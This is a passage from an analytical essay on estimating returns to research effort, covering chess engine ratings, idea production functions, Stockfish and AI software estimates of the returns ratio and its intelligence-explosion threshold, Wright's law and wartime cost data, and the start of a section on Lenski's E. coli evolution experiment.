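Yudkowsky used chess in 2013 to argue that algorithms had recently improved much faster than hardware. He put Deep Blue at a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, and Deep Rybka 3, a program running on a desktop computer, at 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Neither the ratings nor the computing speeds can be compared reliably. Deep Blue built its reputation by playing people, while Rybka's rating came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Deep Blue also had 480 specialized processors, and floating-point operations are a poor measure of their work. His conclusion is probably still right, because Thompson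 and colleagues cite a later estimate that a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 1994 home computer.

By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish list had a rating of 3,558, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Programs have improved since, but their ratings vary with the list and the conditions of play, so only differences within one pool of players mean much. For Stockfish 18, a free program released in January 2026, Computer Chess Index (2026) gives 3,553 in games of about eight seconds a side, 3,627 at one minute and 3,665 at about two and a half minutes. CCRL (2026), another rating group, lists the same program at 4,103 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Stefan Pohl, who runs his own list, fixes Stockfish 19 at 3,905 and calls his unit "Celo", because he thinks no realistic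 human-scale rating exists for programs this strong. Stockfish's developers agree that such a rating is almost impossible, since a person would have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against the program.

The gain per doubling also varies with the openings used in the test. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, includes matches in which Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds a game and the older Stockfish 14 had more. Doubling Stockfish 14's time from 240 to 480 seconds gained it 42 Elo points when the games began from lopsided openings and 12 when they began from more even ones.

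Draws cause most of this difference. Top programs draw nearly every game that starts from an even position, and so many draws keep the ratings close even when one program wins almost all the games that have a winner. The developers therefore also use a "normalized" measure. They play each opening twice with the sides swapped, and compare the pairs a program wins with the pairs it loses. A pair counts double if one program wins both games. Stockfish 17 won about ten pairs for each one it lost when Stockfish 14 had 240 seconds, and about three when Stockfish 14 had 480 seconds. The ratios were nearly the same with either set of openings.

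With the even openings, one doubling of time more than tripled the older program's ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, but it improved the program's odds, calculated from Elo, by only 7 percent. Over that doubling, the first figure corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 1.7 and the second to one with an exponent of about 0.1, so an analyst could report increasing returns or almost none from the same match, depending on the measure.

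The choice of measure can reverse a trend. In equal-time matches from the even openings, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 fell from 108 to 72 Elo points when both went from 10 seconds to 60, while its normalized lead rose from 155 to 205. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says that doubling the speed once gained about 70 points and now gains top programs almost nothing. In another thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that the decline is much smaller without draws.

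### Which unit of output to use

The best measure to use is the quantity that enters the next step of the forecast. Suppose the engine shop cuts a pump's fuel use from 10 litres an hour to 5, and then to 2.5. A farmer with one pump saves 5 litres an hour and then another 2.5, so the second improvement is worth half as much as the first. A farmer who runs as many pumps as a fixed fuel budget allows goes from one pump to two and then to four, so the second improvement is worth twice as much. Forecasting the first farmer's fuel bill therefore requires the level of fuel consumption, while forecasting the second farmer's water supply requires its reciprocal.

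Taking the logarithm gives a halving from 10 litres to 5 litres the same weight as a halving from 10 millilitres to 5 millilitres. This suits a forecast in which improvements multiply something, as productivity multiplies the output of an economy. If the improvements add up instead, the logarithm is unsuitable, because the first halving saves 1,000 times as much as the second.

Rank is a suitable measure of output when the forecast is about a contest. AI Impacts uses it to measure chess progress, and finds that computers took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than any human. But a program that beats everyone cannot rise further in rank, however much it improves. Rank also changes quickly where many competitors are close in ability, so a sudden climb does not necessarily mean a large improvement.

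Value to a user can differ from all of these. A writer for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued that efforts to turn computing power into things people care about have sharply diminishing returns, and used a chart of chess programs' Elo ratings as an example. The chart can't establish this, because people don't value chess programs by the rating point. Output is easier to convert into value in oil exploration. Thompson and colleagues report success rates of 30 to 35 percent for wells drilled without three-dimensional seismic surveys and 70 percent for wells drilled with them. With the surveys, a company drills about 1.4 wells for each success instead of about three, and it can compare the saving with the cost of its computers.

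Measuring output in units of effort can show how far better software can replace hardware. Stockfish's developers did this when they announced that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. This "equivalent time" depends on the starting point, though not on the definition of Elo. In *Useful data* the factor is about 6 in ten-second games and 16 in one-minute games, but 16 is an extrapolation because the largest handicap in the published one-minute results is eightfold.

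Forecasts of reinvestment need a unit that measures how much of the search for improvements the improved system can do. Neither an Elo rating nor the brain volume of a fossil hominid measures that directly, and economists dispute which measure of research output comes closest.

### What to count as effort

In computer chess, a program searches for a good move, and programmers search for a better program. Doubling the program's time per move measures returns only to the first search. The effort in the second includes the programmers' hours, their test games and the computing power used to train the program's neural network.

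Calendar time is the easiest measure to get, but it also reflects whatever else was changing over the same period. Thompson and colleagues estimate that BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling rose by 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in its computing power, and fell by 14 points a year at any given level of computing power as the easier sites ran out. But only drilling uses up sites, and this estimate would still imply a fall of 70 points if the whole industry had stopped drilling for five years.

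Headcount doesn't measure the tools people work with. NOAA, the American weather agency, had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015. Its computing power grew more than a thousandfold over those 18 years, if it kept to its long-run average growth rate. Forecasts improved over the same period, although effort measured by headcount fell.

Measuring effort by the number of researchers also treats them all as equal. Yudkowsky suspected that in many fields exponentially growing investment yields a constant amount of progress each year, because social factors reduce the average researcher's contribution as fast as the number of researchers grows. He acknowledged a less cynical explanation, that later science is harder. A headcount can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the second implies that easy improvements are running out.

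Spending includes equipment and assistants, but a budget that doubles while researchers' pay doubles buys no more research time. Dividing spending by a researcher's wage corrects for this and gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The correction goes too far if pay rose because researchers became more skilled, since it then removes a real increase in effort. It also misses increases in the amount of equipment a budget can buy as equipment gets cheaper. Suppose a laboratory's computer budget rises in line with wages while the cost of computing halves every two years. After ten years the budget buys more than 32 times as much computing power, even though wage-adjusted spending hasn't changed.

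Measuring effort by computing power avoids that problem but doesn't count people's work. Later programs in the chess sample had better ideas as well as more computing power, so the gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power partly reflects the work of programmers. Computing capacity can also differ from the amount used for the task being studied. The NOAA figures cover the agency's whole computer system, not only the part that produces forecasts.

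The number of trials is the measure closest to effort in models of random search, but trials can differ greatly in how much work they take. The Stockfish developers typically need tens of thousands of games to measure a difference between strong versions accurately. Halving the size of a gain roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it, so once gains have shrunk, a trial can take many times the effort of an early one. Counting trials also leaves out the thought that goes into rejecting bad ideas before anyone tests them.

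### Delays and earlier work

Suppose a field's effort doubles every five years, and each project takes ten years to show results. This year's results then come from effort a quarter as large as this year's. As long as the doubling continues, matching each year's results to the same year's effort lowers a fitted power-law curve but doesn't change its exponent, because current effort is always four times the effort that produced the results. But if a government suddenly doubles the funding, the record will show ten years of extra effort with no extra results, which looks just like a depletion of easy improvements.

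Unrecorded work can distort estimates more. Suppose a workshop's output grows as the square root of its cumulative hours, reaching 10 units at 1,000 hours, but its logbook begins only after 8,000 hours. At 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 logged hours, the true totals are 9,000, 10,000 and 12,000, and output is 30, 31.6 and 34.6. Plotted against logged hours, these figures suggest an exponent of about 0.1 instead of 0.5, which makes returns look far too weak. If the analyst counts only the output gained since the logbook began, the figures become 1.7, 3.3 and 6.4, which rise almost in proportion to logged hours and make returns look far too strong.

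Other people may have done some of the missing work. Stockfish's developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a network from Leela, a separate chess project. A count of Stockfish's own effort would leave out all the effort by Leela's developers.

### Many curves from one function

In 2013 Yudkowsky listed about a dozen facts that might bear on whether machine intelligence will get only logarithmic returns. These five show how much the facts differ.

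| Record | Effort | Output | Returns as he describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed chess program | Computing power | Elo rating | Logarithmic |
| Human evolution | Time under selection | Noteworthy changes | No sign of exponentially rising effort |
| World economy | Investment | Economic output | Roughly linear, so exponential over time |
| Intel's processors | Researcher-hours and money | Operations per second | Output grows faster than effort |
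| Some scientific fields | Investment in science | Annual progress | "Sublogarithmic" |

Even the label in the last row holds only if one compares each year's progress with that year's effort. In the same record, cumulative progress is an ordinary logarithmic function of cumulative effort.

Yudkowsky rejected both counting the cases on the list as votes and picking whichever one looks most like AI. Most of these processes behaved regularly, so each curve reflects how its own process works rather than chance. All the facts are true at once, and he concluded that they describe different parts of one function with many variables.

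Suppose the quality of a chess program equals the square root of the product of computing power and programmer-hours. One historian studies a period when only computing power grew, and finds that doubling it raised quality by 41 percent. Another studies a period when both grew together, and finds that doubling both doubled quality. The same function produces both results, so it would be a mistake to count one as evidence for diminishing returns and the other as evidence for linear returns. Someone who knew the function could also predict a case that neither historian saw, such as four times the computing power with half the programmer-hours, which again raises quality by 41 percent.

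Yudkowsky proposed modelling chess in this way, with the programmers' intelligence as another variable. He also pointed out that people with essentially the same brain design produced all the technology in the record. If so, the history of invention contains almost no information about what happens when the inventors' intelligence changes, however many technologies the sample includes.

The argument against voting is sound, but a function with enough variables can fit any list of facts, including a list chosen to support a conclusion. Yudkowsky responded by asking each side to state formally which underlying models it thinks history has ruled out. Until somebody does, the single function is only a reason to distrust simple analogies.

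### Which records survive

People tend to stop measuring a technology once it stops improving, so long, regular series exist mostly for technologies that kept improving. Suppose 100 technologies each have an even chance of stalling in any decade, and nobody keeps records on one that has stalled. After 40 years, about six will have unbroken series, all showing four decades of steady progress. A forecaster who knew only those six would be very confident of a fifth good decade, though each one's chance is one half.

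Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that the trend in computer chips' serial processing speed had broken down in 2004, while transistor density had stayed on trend. Anyone choosing a series in 2013 to represent chip progress would naturally have chosen density, but in 1990 no one could have known which trend would last.

Missing data can also determine which cases enter a sample. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers on protein folding and could extract figures for computing power from only five. Teams that used remarkable amounts may have had more reason to report it. For oil, they meant to study four companies but ended up with only BP. They dropped two for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate fell sharply without explanation in 1992 and often jumped between 0 and 100 percent. Those changes may well have been errors in the data, but dropping Chevron also removed the company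 whose record looked least like steady improvement.

To get a fair sample, researchers should choose it by a rule that someone could have applied at the start, such as taking every component in a 1970 parts catalogue, and follow each one to the end. They also need to find out why a series stopped. If a technology stalled while its engineers kept working on it, that is evidence that the easy improvements had run out, but if its makers abandoned it for something better, it may have had plenty left.

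### A checklist

- Write down the next step of the forecast, and use the unit of output that enters it.
- Plot the record again in at least one other reasonable unit. If the shape changes, report both.
- Check whether the unit has a ceiling or a floor, and how close the record is to it.
- Say whose effort is being counted, and in which search.
- List the inputs that the measure of effort leaves out, and find out whether they grew over the same period.
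- Shift effort earlier by a plausible delay, and see whether an apparent slowdown disappears.
- Estimate the work done before the record begins, including work by other groups.
- Note which variables changed during the record and which stayed fixed. The record says little about those that stayed fixed.
- Ask whether anyone would have kept this series if the technology had stalled, and look for the ones that did.

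## Fitting the curve and knowing what the data cannot tell

After choosing units for output and effort, an analyst needs an equation to fit to them. Economists often start from one that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy, and that others have since applied to crops, medicine and computer hardware. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it and write it as

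(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*.

This is the idea production function. *A* is the level of output reached so far, such as the water a pump delivers per litre of fuel, and the left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*. *I* is the effort spent per year, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent *β* describes depletion. If *β* is 1, the growth rate a given team produces halves each time *A* doubles. If *β* is zero, it never falls. The exponent *λ* describes how growth changes when more people work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many mechanics produce twice as much growth. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41 percent more, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, can therefore fall because of either exponent, but only *β* concerns the density of easy improvements.

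Erdil and colleagues solve the equation by separating the variables, which gives

*A*(*t*)^*β* = *A*(0)^*β* + *βθ* ∫ *I*^*λ* d*t*.

The integral is cumulative effort with a discount for crowding, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes as cumulative research "net of duplication". If *λ* is 1, there is no discount, and the equation becomes a returns curve. Once the starting level no longer matters, *A* grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/*β*. The curve is a straight line when *β* is 1 and a square root when *β* is 2, and it approaches the exponential curve as *β* approaches zero. If *λ* is below 1, the integral also depends on how the effort is spread over time. With *λ* at 0.5, four mechanics working for one year add two units to the integral, while one mechanic working for four years adds four.

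### The ratio *r* and its threshold

Suppose effort grows at a constant rate *g*_*I* for a long time, and output settles into growth at a constant rate *g*_*A*. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. The fall in *A*^(−*β*) has to cancel the rise in *I*^*λ*, which requires *βg*_*A* = *λg*_*I*. Rearranging gives

*r* = *λ*/*β* = *g*_*A*/*g*_*I*.

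This ratio is the number of times output doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of effort. It also determines how growth behaves when output is reinvested in research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers the case where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that effort is proportional to the systems' efficiency. Substituting *I* = *cA* into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* exceeds *β*, so that *r* is above 1, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate, and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date. If *r* is below 1, each doubling lowers the growth rate, and growth keeps slowing but never stops. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

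The threshold of 1 applies only to this loop. Erdil and colleagues also analyze an economy that invests part of its output in capital, where research effort grows with capital. In that economy, growth explodes if *r* + *α* exceeds 1, where *α* is the exponent on capital in the production of goods. With *α* at one third, an *r* of 0.7 would be enough. But Epoch AI warns that the simple loop overstates the case for an explosion if progress also needs experiments and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources they need.

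### Dividing the growth rates

The easiest method is to divide the average growth rate of output by the average growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies it to AI research and defines the growth rate of effort as the average of the growth rates of researchers and computing power, weighted by spending.

The method assumes that growth has already settled to its long-run pace. The assumption fails for a workshop that has always employed the same two mechanics. Its engines improve every year while its effort does not grow, so the ratio is infinite, whatever the true *r* is. More generally, the ratio can overstate *r* for a young project, which can improve much faster than its long-run pace because it has hardly begun to deplete its supply of ideas.

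Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for the chess engine Stockfish. They converted its gains in Elo rating into efficiency, meaning the reduction in computing needed for the same strength, and measured effort by the number of tests on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and effort by 23 percent, a ratio of about 2.4. Their best statistical estimate of *r* is 0.825, about a third of that ratio. If that estimate is right and effort keeps growing at 23 percent a year, efficiency growth should eventually slow to about 19 percent a year.

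### Regression

With frequent measurements, an analyst can estimate *λ* and *β* separately. Taking logarithms of the idea production function gives

log(growth rate) = log *θ* − *β* log *A* + *λ* log *I*,

which ordinary linear regression can fit. The intervals between measurements have to be short enough for effort to stay nearly constant within each one. Output also has to rise in every interval, since the logarithm of zero or of a negative number does not exist. American total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression there. Lengthening the intervals until output rises in all of them would get around the problem, but effort then varies more within each interval.

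### Maximum likelihood

The third method adds chance to the equation and finds the exponents that make the observed record most probable. It can handle years in which output falls, but it needs more data than the other methods and a specific assumption about how luck enters, such as whether each project has its own luck or all the work in a given year shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice changes the estimates substantially.

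They applied the method to American productivity from 1948 to 2014, using data that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had assembled for a study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. The best fit was *β* = 5.42 (standard error 2.5) and *λ* = 1.33 (standard error 0.8), which gives *r* = 0.245. To see how much chance could affect these figures, they used bootstrapping, repeating the fit on 100 artificial versions of the data. In six runs *λ* was negative, which would mean that research slows progress. In the other 94, *r* had a median of 0.251 and a standard error of 0.056.

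The ratio is thus fairly precise if we assume that research helps at all, but the data barely support that assumption. A model in which research effort has no influence fits slightly worse, with a *p*-value of 0.13. Erdil and colleagues think this casts substantial doubt on the precise estimate. However, even a strong influence would be hard to detect in the productivity record, for a reason explained below, so this result is not good evidence that research is useless.

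Stockfish gave a clearer result. From 255 measurements of output and a daily count of tests, they obtained the following estimates.

| Quantity | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| *β* | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| *λ* | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| *r* | 0.825 | 0.15 |

The estimate of *r* lies below the threshold, but a rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.53 to 1.12, so the data don't rule out a value above it. The *p*-value for the influence of testing was 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the record and used it to predict the rest. The fitted model gave the later data about 16 times the probability that a model without effort did. They chose the 80 percent cut so that the first part would include a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, because models fitted only to earlier years could not predict such a jump.

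Growth would also not fade quickly if *r* were just below 1. With these exponents, and effort proportional to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 6 percent. Halving the growth rate would take about twelve doublings, or a 4,000-fold improvement. Values of *r* just above and just below 1 lead to different long-run outcomes, but growth may look much the same for years.

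The standard error leaves out uncertainty about the choice of units, which matters at least as much. Erdil and colleagues treat 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. If a doubling were worth 60 points, the same gains in rating would amount to 1.65 times as many doublings, and *r* would be 1.36. *r* exceeds 1 if a doubling is worth less than about 82 points. Stockfish's own tests show that the value of a doubling varies widely with the openings and the time allowed, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the conversion rate fits the games in which the developers measured their gains.

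### Bayesian inference

For most software, researchers know only the average time efficiency took to double. One average growth rate cannot determine three parameters, so Erdil and colleagues began with a prior distribution, a statement of which values they considered plausible before seeing the data. Their prior was deliberately vague, with a 90 percent interval for *r* from 0.027 to 37.5. They updated it on a single observation for each of four fields, using the number of people publishing on the subject as the measure of effort.

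| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median *r* | 90 percent interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (optimization under linear constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

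One observation narrows the range greatly, but most of that information is just the ratio of growth rates in the last column. The prior pulls the higher ratios down because the analysis tends to attribute unexpectedly slow progress to depletion. A single observation also cannot show whether the equation is right.

Only the interval for logic solvers is entirely above 1, and the evidence behind it is weak. Erdil and colleagues derived the solvers' two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark, in the abstract of a 2020 study, that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate than to any of these four.

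### Two histories that fit equally well

Suppose a field's effort has grown by 20 percent a year for decades and its output by 30 percent. Then *r* is 1.5, which fits both a *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 0.67 and a *λ* of 0.5 with a *β* of 0.33. In the first case, researchers don't get in each other's way, but the easy improvements run out quickly. In the second, crowding wastes much of the extra effort, but the easy improvements run out more slowly. Both cases produce the same record, including the same fall in research productivity.

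The difference appears when effort stops following its trend. If effort becomes constant, the growth rate *g* falls according to

*g*(*t*) = *g*(0) / (1 + *βg*(0)*t*).

If growth starts at 30 percent, it falls after ten years to 0.30/3, or 10 percent, in the first case and 0.30/2, or 15 percent, in the second. The table compares the two cases for several possible futures, with *β* at exactly two thirds or one third and all rates compounding continuously.

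| What happens next | *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.67 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps growing by 20 percent a year | Output grows 30 percent a year | Output grows 30 percent a year |
| Effort stops growing | Growth is 10 percent after ten years | Growth is 15 percent after ten years |
| Output over those ten years | Rises 5.2-fold | Rises 8-fold |
| Effort suddenly doubles | Growth jumps to 60 percent | Growth jumps to 42 percent |
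| Effort becomes proportional to output | Goes to infinity in 10 years | Goes to infinity in 20 years |

A forecaster who knows only *r* can therefore extend the old trend and say whether reinvestment leads to an explosion, but can't say when the explosion would happen.

Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, if the logarithms of output and effort have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size for estimating the two exponents separately is only 1 − *ρ*² times the nominal size. For American productivity and research, *ρ* is 0.974, so 67 years of data give an effective sample of about three. This is why any influence of research could hardly be detected in that record. The number of chess tests varied much less regularly over time, so the same method could estimate both exponents.

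Modellers who need both exponents usually have to assume one. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, sets *λ* for software research at 0.4, takes *r* to be 1.25, and divides *λ* by *r* to get 0.32 for the other exponent. Outside evidence can guide the assumption. Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves, who pooled many studies and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time, which suggests a *λ* well below 1.

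The effects of two kinds of effort are also hard to separate when they grow together. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), existing estimates of returns in AI research come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on the computers.

### Wright's law and the two exponentials

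Manufacturing records have this problem in its purest form. Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, who proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936 and later ran American aircraft production during the war. If *Z* is cumulative production, the law is

cost = constant × *Z*^(−*b*).

When *b* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. Analysts have since fitted the law to many products, and it usually fits well.

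In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that a power law between cost and cumulative production would fit well even if experience did not reduce costs. If cost falls exponentially with time and cumulative production grows exponentially with time, eliminating time from the two equations leaves a power law between cost and production. Suppose the cost of diesel pumps falls exponentially at 7 percent a year and the cumulative number of umbrellas sold grows exponentially at 20 percent a year. These two trends alone make a plot of pump costs against umbrellas on logarithmic scales a straight line, with a slope of −0.35, the ratio of the two rates. Each doubling of umbrellas therefore goes with a fall of about 22 percent in the cost of pumps.

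Fluctuations in production do little to distinguish Wright's law from a simple time trend, because adding up production over many years smooths them out. In one series of American aircraft contracts, the standard deviation of monthly growth was 4.7 percentage points for production but only 0.6 for cumulative production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested forecasts for 51 products and found that the two methods performed about equally well. An earlier comparison of 62 products by Nagy and colleagues put Wright's law marginally ahead, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019).

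If the two models forecast equally well, the choice between them matters only when production departs from its trend. A government considering a subsidy for solar panels needs to know whether the resulting extra production would make them cheaper. A pure time trend predicts no effect, while Wright's law predicts a large one. Forecasters still use both kinds of model. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares one model based on time with three based on Wright's law, which differ in whether they assume a country learns from the whole world's installations or only from its own.

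### The Second World War as an experiment

To separate the two explanations, an analyst needs production to change sharply for reasons unrelated to cost, as it did during the Second World War. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and production later levelled off and fell as battlefield needs changed. Price was one of the government's criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 the government had dropped it and put speed of delivery first.

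Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, assembled three sets of records from the period. The first contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, drawn partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains monthly price indices for contracts in branches of the War Department.

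Ford's M-20 armoured car illustrates the design. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 cars a month by September, and had fallen sharply by the following spring. Hours per car kept falling almost continuously. Cumulative production, the measure of experience, rose much more slowly after the fall in monthly production, so experience no longer rose in step with time. A regression can therefore test whether costs fell faster in the months when experience grew faster. For their main estimates, Lafond and colleagues regressed the change in the logarithm of cost on the change in the logarithm of experience, with a constant to represent progress that would have happened without added experience.

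| Records | Cost fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience | Share due to time | Share due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6 percent | 14 percent | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8 percent | 4 percent | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| Contract prices | 0.8 percent | 7 percent | 54 percent | 46 percent |

They conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally, and *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, keeps that conclusion. Leaving time out would have inflated the estimated exponent on experience by about 17 percent in the labour records and by nearly 80 percent in the other two. The estimates imply that contract prices would have fallen about one and a half times as fast if experience had grown twice as fast.

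The three sources differ in strength. The labour results hold up in nearly every check, but most of those series come from aircraft plants, which were improving unusually fast. Labour hours can also fall because a factory has bought better machines. In the contract data, neither effect is statistically significant when the regression includes only those two. The effect of experience also disappears if each branch has its own time trend, though the margin of error is then wide.

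As production rose during the war, factories also acquired new machinery and military research expanded quickly. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product. "Experience" in their results therefore means whatever grew along with a product's cumulative output, and "time" means whatever improved all products at a common rate. The study supports the claim that increasing production lowers costs, but it doesn't show whether workers' practice, new equipment or research was responsible.

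The same approach could work for research. Ho and Whitfill, in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves its software. Randomization would make effort vary independently of time, which it does not do in the historical record, although only a few companies could afford to run these tests at the scale of the largest AI systems.

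### When improvement causes effort

Wright's law assumes that production lowers cost. Lower prices also raise sales, and the economist William Nordhaus showed how this can produce a learning curve without any learning. In his model, progress from outside the industry lowers cost by a fraction *a* each year, and experience lowers it with exponent *b*. Demand grows by *d* a year of its own accord, and by a further *ε* percent for each percent that the price falls. If everything grows exponentially, the exponent that an analyst will find by comparing cost with experience is

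(*a* + *bd*) / (*aε* + *d*).

The apparent exponent equals *b* only if there is no outside progress or if *bε* is exactly 1. Suppose outside progress lowers cost by 3 percent a year, experience has no effect, and demand grows only because the price falls, rising 2 percent for each 1 percent drop. Production then grows by 6 percent a year, and the apparent exponent is 0.5. The analyst would report that each doubling of production cuts cost by 29 percent, but a subsidy that raised production would not cut cost at all. The apparent exponent here is 1/*ε*, so it depends only on how customers respond to price and contains no information about the factory.

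In research, funders take the place of customers. Effort will appear more productive than it is if they move money into fields that have just started to do well, and less productive if they add people to fields that are stuck. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that this could have distorted their chess estimate in either direction, since people may run more tests when the work looks promising.

The clearest sign of reverse causation is that costs or results improve before effort rises. Timing alone isn't conclusive, since a funder who foresees a breakthrough may spend before it arrives. Another sign is that the coefficient on effort shrinks towards zero when the analyst uses only changes in effort that had outside causes, such as a war or an unrelated budget cut.

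The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses one for a related question, whether AI companies replace researchers with computing power when researchers become more expensive. Its instrument is the local wage for skilled workers, on the argument that citywide wages are unlikely to change how AI research works. Erdil and colleagues found no instrument they trusted for their own estimates.

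### Lags

A lag has the opposite pattern, with effort rising first and results following. As in the earlier example of ten-year projects, it is hidden while effort grows steadily and looks like depletion after effort jumps. Just after effort is cut, progress is above the fitted curve because work already under way still produces results. A regression that matches each year's progress with the same year's effort will then tend to underestimate *λ*.

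The test is to refit the equation with effort from one, two or more years earlier and see whether the fit improves and *λ* rises. Lafond and colleagues did this for wartime production, replacing experience with its earlier value, and the results barely changed. This suggests that lags matter little in factories, where a better method can save hours within weeks. Research that takes a decade to reach a product needs much longer lags, and each year of lag removes a year from the usable record.

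### Short series

With few observations, the estimate may be wrong in either direction, and it will move a good deal when the analyst adds or removes a year or two. For the steady case, the 2017 paper by Lafond and colleagues works out what this does to forecasts. If *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record and *τ* is the number of years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to

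*τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

The variance of the forecast has two terms. The first comes from good or bad luck still to come. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it grows with the square of the horizon because the same error is repeated every year. For a ten-year forecast, the variance is 10 units if the slope is known exactly, 15 if it is estimated from twenty years of data, and 30 if it is estimated from five.

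Irregular effort reduces the second term, the error from the slope. Suppose experience has grown by an average of 10 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the average stays the same in future. The error from the slope then contributes half as much variance as it would if growth had been perfectly steady. A bumpy record therefore provides more information about the effect of effort than a smooth one of the same length, even though the smooth one looks more trustworthy on a chart.

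Short records make ratios especially unreliable. In the American productivity data, the standard error of *r* was 17.4 when Erdil and colleagues kept the runs with negative *λ*, because dividing one uncertain number by another sometimes means dividing by nearly zero. Adding variables can explain more of the past, but with short records even a second parameter often makes forecasts worse. The 2017 study checked its method by hindcasting, which means fitting the curve only to the years before some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. It used windows of just five yearly changes and the true later production figures, so its tests measured errors in the link between production and cost, but not errors in predicting production itself.

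## Bacteria and yeast: where both quantities can be measured

Experiments with microbes avoid many of the problems with industrial records. Biologists can keep the population size and the environment steady for decades, count effort as the number of mutations tried, and run the same search in several flasks at once. Bacteria survive freezing, so biologists can also thaw an ancestor and compare it with its descendants. Above all, they can measure the density of easy improvements separately from the returns curve. To do this, they make thousands of mutants of one strain and count how many grow faster than the original, whereas nobody can list and test every change that engineers might have made to a 1950 aeroplane.

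### Lenski's twelve populations

The best-known of these experiments began in 1988. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski describes it as a way to explore open-ended questions about how evolution proceeds and how repeatable it is. Its twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* descend from a single strain, but half carry a mutation that lets them use the sugar arabinose. Each day researchers move 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, where a small amount of glucose limits growth. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The researchers freeze a sample every 500 generations.

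Effort is easy to estimate here. In *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Good and Desai (2014) put the population size for this purpose at about 30 million and the mutation rate at no more than 0.0007 per cell per generation. Each population therefore produces at most 21,000 mutations a generation, or about a billion over 50,000 generations. As long as both figures hold steady, effort is proportional to the number of generations, so time is a fair measure of it.

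To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain of the opposite arabinose type. The two types form red and white colonies on a special plate, so counting colonies before and after the competition shows how much each has grown. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates. If the ancestor doubles 5 times while its descendant doubles 8.5 times, the descendant's fitness is 1.7, and a mixture that started with equal numbers of each ends with about 11 descendant cells for every ancestor cell.

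A single figure for a mutation's advantage is a slight simplification, because the advantage can depend on how common the mutant is. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports this dependence in tests of five beneficial mutations from early in the experiment.

### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

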